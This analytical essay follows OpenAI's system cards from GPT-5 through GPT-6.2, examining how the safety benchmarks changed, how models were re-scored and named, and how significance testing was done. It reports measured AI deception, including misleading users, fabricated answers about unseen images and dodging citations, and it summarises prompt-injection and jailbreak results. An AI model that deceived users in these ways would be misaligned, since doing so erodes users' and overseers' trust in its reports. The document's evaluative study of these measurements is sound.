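OpenAI wrote two new tests. One checks for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the October version and on the 15 August version, which it had released before the tests existed. From the August version to the October version, the emotional-reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 and the mental-health score from 0.273 to 0.926.

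The other tests in the addendum also cover both versions. Results on one of them, SimpleQA, got slightly worse, with accuracy falling from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rising from 0.49 to 0.52. The addendum appeared more than three weeks after the October update went live, but GPT-4o users got no such document for the April 2025 update.

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low, and a later model would probably score higher even if it were no better overall. The improvement from 0.273 to 0.926 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it would probably have been smaller on a test written before anyone had looked at the old model's mistakes.

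The October document's scores also shouldn't be compared with later ones. The GPT-5.1 addendum, published sixteen days afterward, gave the August version an emotional-reliance score of 0.688, while the October document had given it 0.507. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve.

### What GPT-5.2 restored

In December OpenAI brought back most of the capability tests it had left out in November, although it gives many of the results only in charts. For biology it ran four of the five tests in the GPT-5 card. The missing test consists of long questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI may have dropped it because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had refused every prompt, and the test can't measure the knowledge of a model that always refuses.

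Refusals also affected one of the tests OpenAI kept. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models because it refused more often. When refusals were counted as correct, it scored 83%, above the experts' consensus score of 80%. The Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, so the lower score is a poor guide to capability.

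OpenAI repeated four self-improvement tests, including one in which models try to reproduce published AI research. It left out two software-engineering tests and the outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously. It expanded the cybersecurity section with a test on flaws in real web applications, where GPT-5.2 Thinking scored eight percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking and eleven lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI again concluded that the new models had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement, but this time it published its evidence.

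The December document also contains results for GPT-5.1 that its own addendum lacked:

| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in real traffic | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Deception in impossible coding tasks | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Deception when browsing tools fail | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Answering questions about a missing image | 9% | about 34% | 54% to 89% |
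| Following policy on cyberattack requests in real traffic (higher is better) | 90.0% | 86.6% | 96.6% |

The last row comes entirely from the December document. In the other rows, the GPT-5 figures come from the August card, and the methods may not match exactly. In December, OpenAI split the missing-image test by how strictly the prompt dictated the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking did worst when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number. OpenAI interprets this as the model putting the instruction ahead of admitting that it could not see the image. For real traffic, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's rate as far below GPT-5.1's and slightly below GPT-5's, so it evidently considers the three rates comparable.

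OpenAI's monitoring found that GPT-5.1 Thinking misled users more than three times as often as its predecessor. Readers could not have learned this from the addendum, which has no deception test. OpenAI may not have had the figure by 12 November, but it had published the equivalent figure for GPT-5 when that model launched. OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists two more deceptive behaviors that its research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

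Similarly, GPT-5.1 Instant scored only 0.575 against prompt injection attacks hidden in simulated email, while GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.997. OpenAI cautions that these attacks come from the same data it used in training, so the newer score does not show that the model would resist unfamiliar ones. Companies connecting GPT-5.1 to their email could have benefited from knowing its low score a month earlier.

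### Whether a small change needs only a small document

There is a sensible case for short addenda. OpenAI noted in the Preparedness Framework that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies. If every minor release required a 125,000-character card, the company might release improvements more slowly or, more likely, publish nothing about some of them. A four-page addendum that honestly reports regressions is much better than no documentation.

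Earlier tests can also cover later models if the testers allowed for further improvement, as METR did in the GPT-5 card. It judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them seriously about its abilities or to copy itself and survive on its own. It added that these conclusions would probably hold for a further improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI could rely on that judgment for GPT-5.1, provided the step was small enough. METR had estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. The same estimate for GPT-5.1 in the addendum would have shown whether the new step was small enough.

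On the content tests, the small changes between models did not add up to a decline, despite the objection that small steps accumulate. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.859 for harassment and 0.923 for hate, both higher than gpt-5-thinking's original scores. Because OpenAI kept publishing these scores, readers could see them fall and then recover.

Cyberattack capability is a better example of what the critics fear. In August, gpt-5-thinking failed all five of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, with thirty attempts at each. In December, GPT-5.2 succeeded at all five at least once in sixteen attempts, though the tests were not quite identical because OpenAI had repaired one of the scenarios in between. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a similar jump on hacking puzzles, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max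 in November. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, published in the middle of this rise, OpenAI's only comment on cyberattack capability is that the models, like GPT-5, were not plausibly near the threshold.

Six days after that addendum, OpenAI wrote in the Codex-Max card that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated the forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, a week after it had seen no plausible chance of GPT-5.2 crossing the threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes the next coding model as the first release that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution it took without definitive proof. These statements are consistent, since a model can be clearly below a threshold that its successor may cross. But a reader who sees only the verdict on each release can't tell that the models were getting closer to the threshold.

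OpenAI re-tested cyberattack capability thoroughly in the Codex-Max card and again for GPT-5.2, so the gap on that subject lasted days or weeks, but it lasted longer on other subjects. In August, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had become worse at following the instruction hierarchy and promised a fix. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the GPT-5.2 update includes a score for this, so four months and two releases later, a reader of the three documents still could not tell whether the fix had worked.

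## Changed tests and re-scored models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI published content-safety scores with each main GPT-5 release, even when a short addendum left out almost everything else. These scores would be the easiest way to follow the models over a whole year if the scores of models already on sale hadn't kept changing. For requests involving non-violent crime, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a not_unsafe score of 0.853 in November 2025, 0.656 in March 2026 and 0.907 in May. It is more likely that the test changed than that the model became much worse and then better than it had been in November.

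### From the Standard set to Production Benchmarks

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI reported results on two test sets, Standard and Production Benchmarks. The Standard set was saturated, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on it soon. OpenAI had first used the harder Production Benchmarks for ChatGPT agent. On these, for example, the older reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.724 for threatening hateful content.

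For that one release, OpenAI ran both sets on gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3, so readers could see how much of the drop in scores came from the harder test. From the October addendum on, it published only the Production Benchmarks.

Failure rates on the new benchmarks are far above those in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives both rates for harassment. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the benchmark conversations. OpenAI also had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of its replies would break the harassment policy, roughly one three-hundredth of the benchmark rate.

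OpenAI kept changing the benchmarks. Its tests for mental health and emotional reliance, introduced in October 2025, originally used fixed conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) replaced these with conversations in which a simulated user responds to the model. With the new version, GPT-5.1 Instant's mental-health score fell from 0.883 to 0.832, while GPT-5.1 Thinking's rose from 0.684 to 0.753. OpenAI describes the new metric inconsistently, both as a check for whether any reply in a conversation breaks policy and as the share of replies that don't. A conversation with one bad reply in ten would fail completely under the first description and score 0.9 under the second.

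The tables also gained and lost other rows. The December table was the last to include personal data. Despite its name, the "self-harm (standard)" row in the 2026 tables belongs to the Production Benchmarks, not the old Standard set. "Standard" here distinguishes it from the test with simulated users.

### Merged and renamed categories

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May, explains two changes to the categories. OpenAI merged "harassment" with "hate" because the two tests overlapped. It also renamed "violence" to "gore" because the category covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content and readers could confuse it with requests for help with violent crime. OpenAI said that the second change affected only the name.

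The hate and harassment rows had already changed. There were three in October 2025 (non-violent hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment) and two in November. The GPT-5.3 Instant card had one hate row and no harassment row, although the cards for the reasoning models GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 still listed both.

After the merger, the weakest result no longer appeared separately. In the April table, harassment was the lowest-scoring category for all four models, with scores from 0.706 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.822 for GPT-5.5. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed a perfect 1.000 for GPT-5.5 in the merged category.

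Merging alone can't produce that score. If OpenAI had simply pooled the two sets of prompts, the new score would be a weighted average of the old ones:

S(merged) = w × S(hate) + (1 − w) × S(harassment), with w between 0 and 1

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate and 0.822 for harassment in April, so the pooled score would have to lie between them. For the score to reach 1.000, OpenAI must have removed every prompt that GPT-5.5 failed, changed how the grader marked the replies, or tested a different version of the model.

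According to a footnote in the April card, OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had lowered the hate score, although its policies allow such translations. If OpenAI then corrected the grader or dropped those prompts, the hate score would rise, which may partly explain the jump in scores. This doesn't explain what happened to the harassment failures. The jump also didn't come as soon as OpenAI merged the categories, since the four Instant models still scored between 0.827 and 0.923 in the May card.

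All 24 scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking in the July table match the April ones to three decimal places. The hate scores should have changed if OpenAI had re-tested those models on the merged set, so it seems to have re-tested only GPT-5.5 and copied the other columns. GPT-5.4's 0.943 for hate and GPT-5.5's 1.000 therefore appear side by side but probably come from different tests.

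### StrongReject and its replacement

StrongReject, the jailbreak benchmark from the 2025 hub, went through several versions in a few months. On the hub, OpenAI scored models on only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI instead used the not_unsafe metric and gave separate scores for four kinds of harm, all above 0.93.

The next two addenda both cover the 15 August snapshot of GPT-5 Instant, so they show how the test changed while the model stayed the same. In October, OpenAI gave that snapshot four scores between 0.926 and 0.967. In November, it gave the same snapshot a single score of 0.683, which is again too low to be an average of the earlier four.

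There is a likely explanation in the December update, where OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the benchmark. It had removed the examples on which all its models, including the old GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Filtering of this kind leaves the number of failures unchanged but divides it by a smaller total:

new failure rate = old failure rate ÷ share of examples kept

If the four kinds of harm are weighted equally, the August snapshot's failure rate rose from about 5.3% in October to 31.7% in November. The filter would have had to keep about 17% of the examples to cause that rise. The same calculation gives 21% for the 3 October snapshot, whose failure rate rose from about 3.1% to 15%. These two results are close, and two of the Instant models have the same scores in December as in November, so OpenAI had probably filtered the test by November and only mentioned it in December.

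OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) replaced StrongReject with attacks derived from the company's own red teaming, which run over several turns and adapt to the model's replies. GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored only slightly apart on the filtered StrongReject, at 0.959 and 0.975, but OpenAI reported a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 on the new attacks.

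OpenAI published the new jailbreak results only as charts of a "worst-case defender success rate", which falls as the attacker gets a larger budget. In the May card, OpenAI called the results, including a regression from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected the comparison to change as it improved the test. The last jailbreak scores published in a table are from December 2025, and they can't be compared with the charts.

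### What the notes on comparability cover

OpenAI attached two warnings to these tables. The first says that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. It dates back at least to the GPT-5 card of August 2025 but is missing from the October and November addenda. OpenAI restored it in December for all previously launched models, and it appears in every main card of 2026. In December OpenAI also added the second warning, that the tests themselves are "subject to some variation".

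The other, much broader warning seems to appear first in the GPT-5 series in the GPT-5.6 card of 9 July 2026. It says that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores outside the current table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with those in it. The April and May cards contain only a narrower version for HealthBench, a test of health advice, which OpenAI had reimplemented and re-scored. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update with two new ChatGPT models, stated explicitly that the warning applied to scores from previous system cards.

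By July the broader warning was overdue. These are GPT-5.1 Instant's scores in four successive documents:

| Category | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behavior | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.656 | 0.907 |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Violence, later gore | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.844 |
| Sexual content | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
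| Extremism | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The first row was called just "illicit" in December, and the March card labels the third "graphic violence or physical injury".) A change of 0.25 in two months is more than a slight variation.

The first warning also doesn't fully describe the tables. The December scores for GPT-5.1 Instant are copied from November, and the July table also has copied columns. OpenAI printed the same HealthBench scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in August as in May, including the average reply lengths of 1,724 and 1,922 characters. A new run would almost certainly have produced slightly different lengths. Some comparison scores are therefore new and others are old, and OpenAI does not mark which.

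### Two models in two cards

The May and August cards both include GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI did re-test both on the content benchmarks. The August card lists GPT-5.5 Instant three times, once without a label and twice as later updates. The scores below are for the unlabeled version, presumably the one from the May card.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
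|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| Non-violent illicit behavior | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.810 | 0.829 |

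The differences, in points, come from subtracting across the table. The first two columns show how much the score for a model with the same name changed between the cards, and the last two show how GPT-5.5 Instant compares with GPT-5.3 Instant within each card.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May to August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May to August | GPT-5.5 minus GPT-5.3, May | GPT-5.5 minus GPT-5.3, August |
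|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | −2.4 | −2.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Non-violent illicit behavior | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Extremism | −5.7 | −1.8 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Hate | +9.6 | +17.3 | −7.7 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | −3.8 | −3.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gore | −5.5 | −9.9 | −16.4 | −20.8 |
| Sexual content | +3.1 | +3.0 | −5.1 | −5.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +2.7 | +1.9 | −3.5 | −4.3 |

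Between the May and August cards, the average absolute change in score was 4.2 points for GPT-5.3 Instant and 4.9 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The two models differ by 5.4 points in the May card and 4.5 in the August card. So the choice of card affects a score about as much as the choice of model, and more for violent illicit behavior, hate and self-harm.

Comparing scores from different cards can therefore give the wrong answer. On hate, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 7.7 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in the May card, and the two models tie in the August card. Comparing GPT-5.3 Instant's May score (0.904) with GPT-5.5 Instant's August score (1.000) would instead show a 9.6-point improvement.

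The comparisons within each card are steadier. In five of the eight categories, the difference between the models changed by less than one point from May to August. It changed by 4.4 points in gore, but both cards show a large decline there. In several categories, the two models' scores also changed by nearly the same amount, such as 3.1 and 3.0 points for sexual content. This suggests that the test changed, since OpenAI is unlikely to have altered two separate models to the same extent.

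### Linking the cards through the common models

The same differences can be used to compare models that never appear in the same table. GPT-5.2 Instant is in the May card but not the August one, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two new ChatGPT models, is only in the August card. GPT-5.2 Instant's missing August score can be estimated by adding the shift of a common model C to its May score:

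S(GPT-5.2, August) ≈ S(GPT-5.2, May) + [S(C, August) − S(C, May)]

Using GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in turn as C gives a range. For self-harm, the May score of 0.936 becomes 0.898 or 0.902.

| Category | GPT-5.2 Instant, May | Estimate for August | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Difference as printed | Difference after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.959 | 0.935 to 0.938 | 0.959 | 0.0 | +2.1 to +2.4 |
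| Non-violent illicit behavior | 0.947 | 0.947 to 0.954 | 0.997 | +5.0 | +4.3 to +5.0 |
| Extremism | 0.981 | 0.924 to 0.963 | 0.906 | −7.5 | −5.7 to −1.8 |
| Hate | 0.852 | 0.948 to 1.025 | 0.982 | +13.0 | −4.3 to +3.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.936 | 0.898 to 0.902 | 0.934 | −0.2 | +3.2 to +3.6 |
| Gore | 0.766 | 0.667 to 0.711 | 0.765 | −0.1 | +5.4 to +9.8 |
| Sexual content | 0.940 | 0.970 to 0.971 | 0.914 | −2.6 | −5.7 to −5.6 |
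| Sexual content involving minors | 0.908 | 0.927 to 0.935 | 0.922 | +1.4 | −1.3 to −0.5 |

The models look equally good on self-harm and gore in the printed scores. After linking, GPT-5.6 Sol looks better on both, its apparent 13-point lead on hate may disappear, and its decline on sexual content roughly doubles.

This calculation assumes that the common model is the same snapshot in both cards, which may not be true for GPT-5.3 Instant, given OpenAI's warning about "latest versions". It also assumes that the new test shifts every model's score by the same number of points. Two models appear in both cards, so this second assumption can be checked by using GPT-5.3 Instant's shift to predict GPT-5.5 Instant's August scores. The prediction is within one point in five categories, but is off by 3.9 points for extremism, 4.4 for gore and 7.7 for hate.

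The hate estimate of 1.025 is impossible because scores cannot exceed 1.000. Both common models reached that ceiling in August, so their shifts show only how far below it each was in May. For gore, it works better to assume that failure rates rose by a similar factor across models. GPT-5.3 Instant's rose by a factor of 1.41 and GPT-5.5 Instant's by 1.33. Multiplying GPT-5.2 Instant's failure rate by those factors gives an estimated August score of 0.669 to 0.688, a narrower range than before and still below GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

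I would trust the linked figures for self-harm and sexual content more than the printed ones, and neither for hate.

### The paired McNemar test

In the May card, OpenAI marked GPT-5.5 Instant's declines on gore (−16.4 points) and sexual content (−5.1) as statistically significant, but not those on hate (−7.7) or extremism (−5.7), although both were larger than the decline on sexual content. This is because it used an exact paired McNemar test.

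"Paired" means that both models answer the same prompts. Prompts that both pass or both fail reveal nothing about which model is safer, so the test ignores them. It uses only b, the number of prompts that the old model passed and the new one failed, and c, the number for which it was the other way round. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. With n = b + c and m the smaller of the two counts, the p-value is

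p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n, and p is capped at 1. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

OpenAI does not publish b, c or the number of prompts, but the extremism scores in the May and August tables are all multiples of 1/53, after rounding, which suggests a test of 53 prompts. On that count, GPT-5.3 Instant passed all of them in May and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, so b = 3, c = 0 and p = 2 ÷ 2³ = 0.25. The 5.7-point fall is a difference of three replies, and a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

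The result for hate is similar. The two models' May scores, 0.904 and 0.827, would fit five and nine failures on a test of 52 prompts. Even if the newer model failed the same five prompts as the older one and four more, p would be 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05, though OpenAI doesn't state which threshold it uses. The sexual content test must have had more than a hundred prompts for its decline of 5.1 points to be significant at the 0.05 level.

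When OpenAI calls two models "comparable", it means only that it found no significant difference. With about fifty prompts, a test can easily miss a real decline of several points. OpenAI also tested eight categories, and if the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 34%. The May card mentions no correction for multiple testing.

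OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant only against the model it replaced. In the May table, four successive Instant models score 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 on sexual content involving minors. The last drop, of 3.5 points, was not significant, and OpenAI did not report a test of the full 11.4-point decline.

Readers can't apply the McNemar test across cards because it requires both models' results on each prompt, with the same prompts and grader, and the cards contain only totals. They therefore can't use it to determine whether the drop in GPT-5.3 Instant's extremism score between May and August was due to chance, a new snapshot or a stricter grader. In August, OpenAI again described some differences as significant, including a decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's gore score, but it didn't name the test or mark the significant results in the table.

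### Why re-testing is still the better comparison

Re-tested scores are almost always better than old printed ones for comparing two models. On self-harm prompts with images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.923 in August, about five points higher than the 0.871 that GPT-5.3 Instant scored when OpenAI re-tested it that month on the newer test. Using GPT-5.3 Instant's score of 0.993 from the May card would instead make GPT-5.6 Sol look seven points worse.

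Re-testing can also correct mistakes that would remain if a company kept every old score fixed for consistency. The GPT-5.1 addendum reported a doubtful score of 0.936 for GPT-5.1 Thinking on the same kind of prompt. In March 2026 the model scored 0.987, above its predecessor's 0.976 in the original comparison, so the regression was probably a grader error.

However, re-testing an old model is weak evidence of whether the company's earlier claims about it were right. In the March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement over GPT-5.2 Thinking on non-violent illicit behavior, from 0.923 to 1.000. In the April card, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.993 and GPT-5.4 Thinking still scored 1.000. The improvement had shrunk from 0.077 to 0.007, and OpenAI did not comment on the change.

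GPT-5.1 Thinking's score rose even more between those two cards, from 0.837 to 0.990, so the test had probably become easier or the grader more lenient. GPT-5.4 Thinking's scores stayed the same in all nine categories. Perhaps OpenAI had already used the newer test on it in March and compared its scores with older models' results on the previous test, in which case much of the improvement wasn't real. Or perhaps the March comparison was sound, and the April test was too easy to show the difference. The March PDF still contains the claim of improvement, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published either set of prompts, the graders, or the results for individual prompts.

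## Changing model names, from GPT-5 Instant to GPT-6.2 Astra

Even when two models are tested the same way, a reader has to know which older model to compare the new one with. For most of the GPT-5 generation this was easy, because OpenAI numbered its models and called the faster ones Instant and the slower ones Thinking. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, followed GPT-5.1 Instant. In July 2026, however, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In August, Sol and Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

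OpenAI introduced more model names in the autumn. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, introduced a model more capable than Sol. On 22 September, the company announced two cheaper models in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* and documented them in an appendix to Astra's card. A week later, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced an upgrade. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card dated 7 October, accompanied the launch of GPT-6 for ChatGPT users. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) added new versions of Astra and Sol on 17 November.

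The table lists these models in order of release. The last column shows the main older models that OpenAI used for comparison.

| Date | Name users saw | Label in OpenAI's documents | Document | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5, later GPT-5 Instant | gpt-5-main | GPT-5 card | GPT-4o |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5 card | o3 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | gpt-5-instant-aug15, gpt-5-instant-oct3 | October addendum | the 15 August version |
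| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | same | GPT-5.1 addendum | GPT-5 Instant (both versions), gpt-5-thinking |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | same | GPT-5.2 update | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | same | own card | earlier Instant models |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | same | own card | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, later GPT-5.5 Thinking | own card | earlier Thinking models |
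| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | same | own card | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| May and June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | May Update, June Update | scores in the August card | original GPT-5.5 Instant listed alongside |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | later marked "July" | GPT-5.6 card | GPT-5.5 and earlier Thinking models |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, in ChatGPT | marked "August" | August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, June Update |
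| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | same | Astra card | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | same | appendix to the Astra card | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra |
| 29 Sept 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | same | launch post | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| 7 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in ChatGPT | "October 2026 update" | October card | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
| 26 Oct 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | same | addendum to the Astra card | title points to GPT-6 Astra, name to GPT-5.6 Terra |
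| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | same | GPT-6.2 card | GPT-6 Astra |

Version numbers don't always match the order in which users get the models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), a report by an independent testing company, treats the older Sol as obsolete by 29 September. But as Schenck (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, the new model was not yet available for ordinary chats. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, eight days after GPT-6.1 Sol came out. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it misbehaved, so that model has no row, and GPT-6.2 Astra's released predecessor is GPT-6 Astra.

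OpenAI published its results for gpt-5-main on 7 August 2025, but the first dated version of GPT-5 Instant is from 15 August. The names don't show whether the two were the same model.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider that controls how much effort goes into a reply. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, which handles professional tasks, kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported the split the next day. For months afterward, "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either model, depending on the product and the date.

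OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month in the August card and writes that the new ones "do not replace" the old ones. This works as long as people who quote the card include the month. A company whose programmers use Codex might read that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on disallowed sexual content without realizing that the score belongs to the ChatGPT version. OpenAI also tested that version at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use ChatGPT that way.

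Later documents show how easily the month gets left out. OpenAI regularly tests whether its models refuse dangerous biology requests. It reports one score for severe threats and another for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful applications. The October figures below come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October card.

| Document | Name | Severe | Dual use |
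|---|---|---|---|
| August card | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| August card | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| September appendix | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| September appendix | GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| October card, as reported by 鲍 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| October card, as reported by 鲍 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.980 | 0.971 |

The September appendix doesn't give a month for GPT-5.6 Sol, but both scores match the July version. The scores in 鲍's report match the August version, so OpenAI seems to have used a different GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline each time. Both choices are defensible, since the October launch replaced the August models in ChatGPT. But someone who knew only the names would conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had become safer between September and October while GPT-6 Sol had become less safe.

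The names "GPT-6 Sol" and "GPT-6 Luna" probably also cover two versions each, since OpenAI called the October release an update. The scores for Luna differ most. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find security flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2% in the September appendix and 48.5% in 鲍's account of the October card. Different test settings could explain some of the difference, but a citation of either score still needs a date.

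Dated labels solve most of this problem with almost no effort. In the October 2025 addendum, for example, OpenAI gave exact dates for both versions of GPT-5 Instant. A label with only the month is less precise, and would not distinguish two versions of Sol if OpenAI released both in the same month, but it is much better than the name alone.

### What came before GPT-5.6 Sol

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol has at least two possible predecessors: July's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same name, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant in its content-safety tests, which makes sense for people who want to know whether their chatbot has gotten worse.

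But OpenAI used the name GPT-5.5 Instant for three models. It released the original on 4 May and updated it later that month and again in June. The August card has scores for all three, so a reader can compare GPT-5.6 Sol with each. The differences are in points, and a positive number means GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Against the original GPT-5.5 Instant | Against the May update | Against the June update |
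|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.959 | +4.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Non-violent illicit behavior | 0.997 | +4.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.906 | −1.9 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Hate | 0.982 | −1.8 | −1.8 | +1.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.934 | +9.0 | +5.9 | −0.3 |
| Gore | 0.765 | +16.1 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| Sexual content | 0.914 | +7.8 | −7.5 | −5.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.922 | +9.3 | −6.9 | −1.7 |

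GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in six categories and worse in two, but it did better than the June update in only two and worse in six. The difference changes most for gore, from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 6, and the average difference falls from +5.9 points to −2.0. All the scores come from the same system card table.

For comparison, OpenAI chose the June update, the model people were using when Sol arrived. It reported statistically significant differences for gore and sexual content, and none in the other six categories. OpenAI could have made a more flattering comparison with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which also had a published system card. Readers might not have objected, since ChatGPT had used the name "GPT-5.5 Instant" for both versions.

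The same card has a similar reversal for simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, above the original GPT-5.5 Instant at 0.839 but well below the June update at 0.967. OpenAI called this a significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

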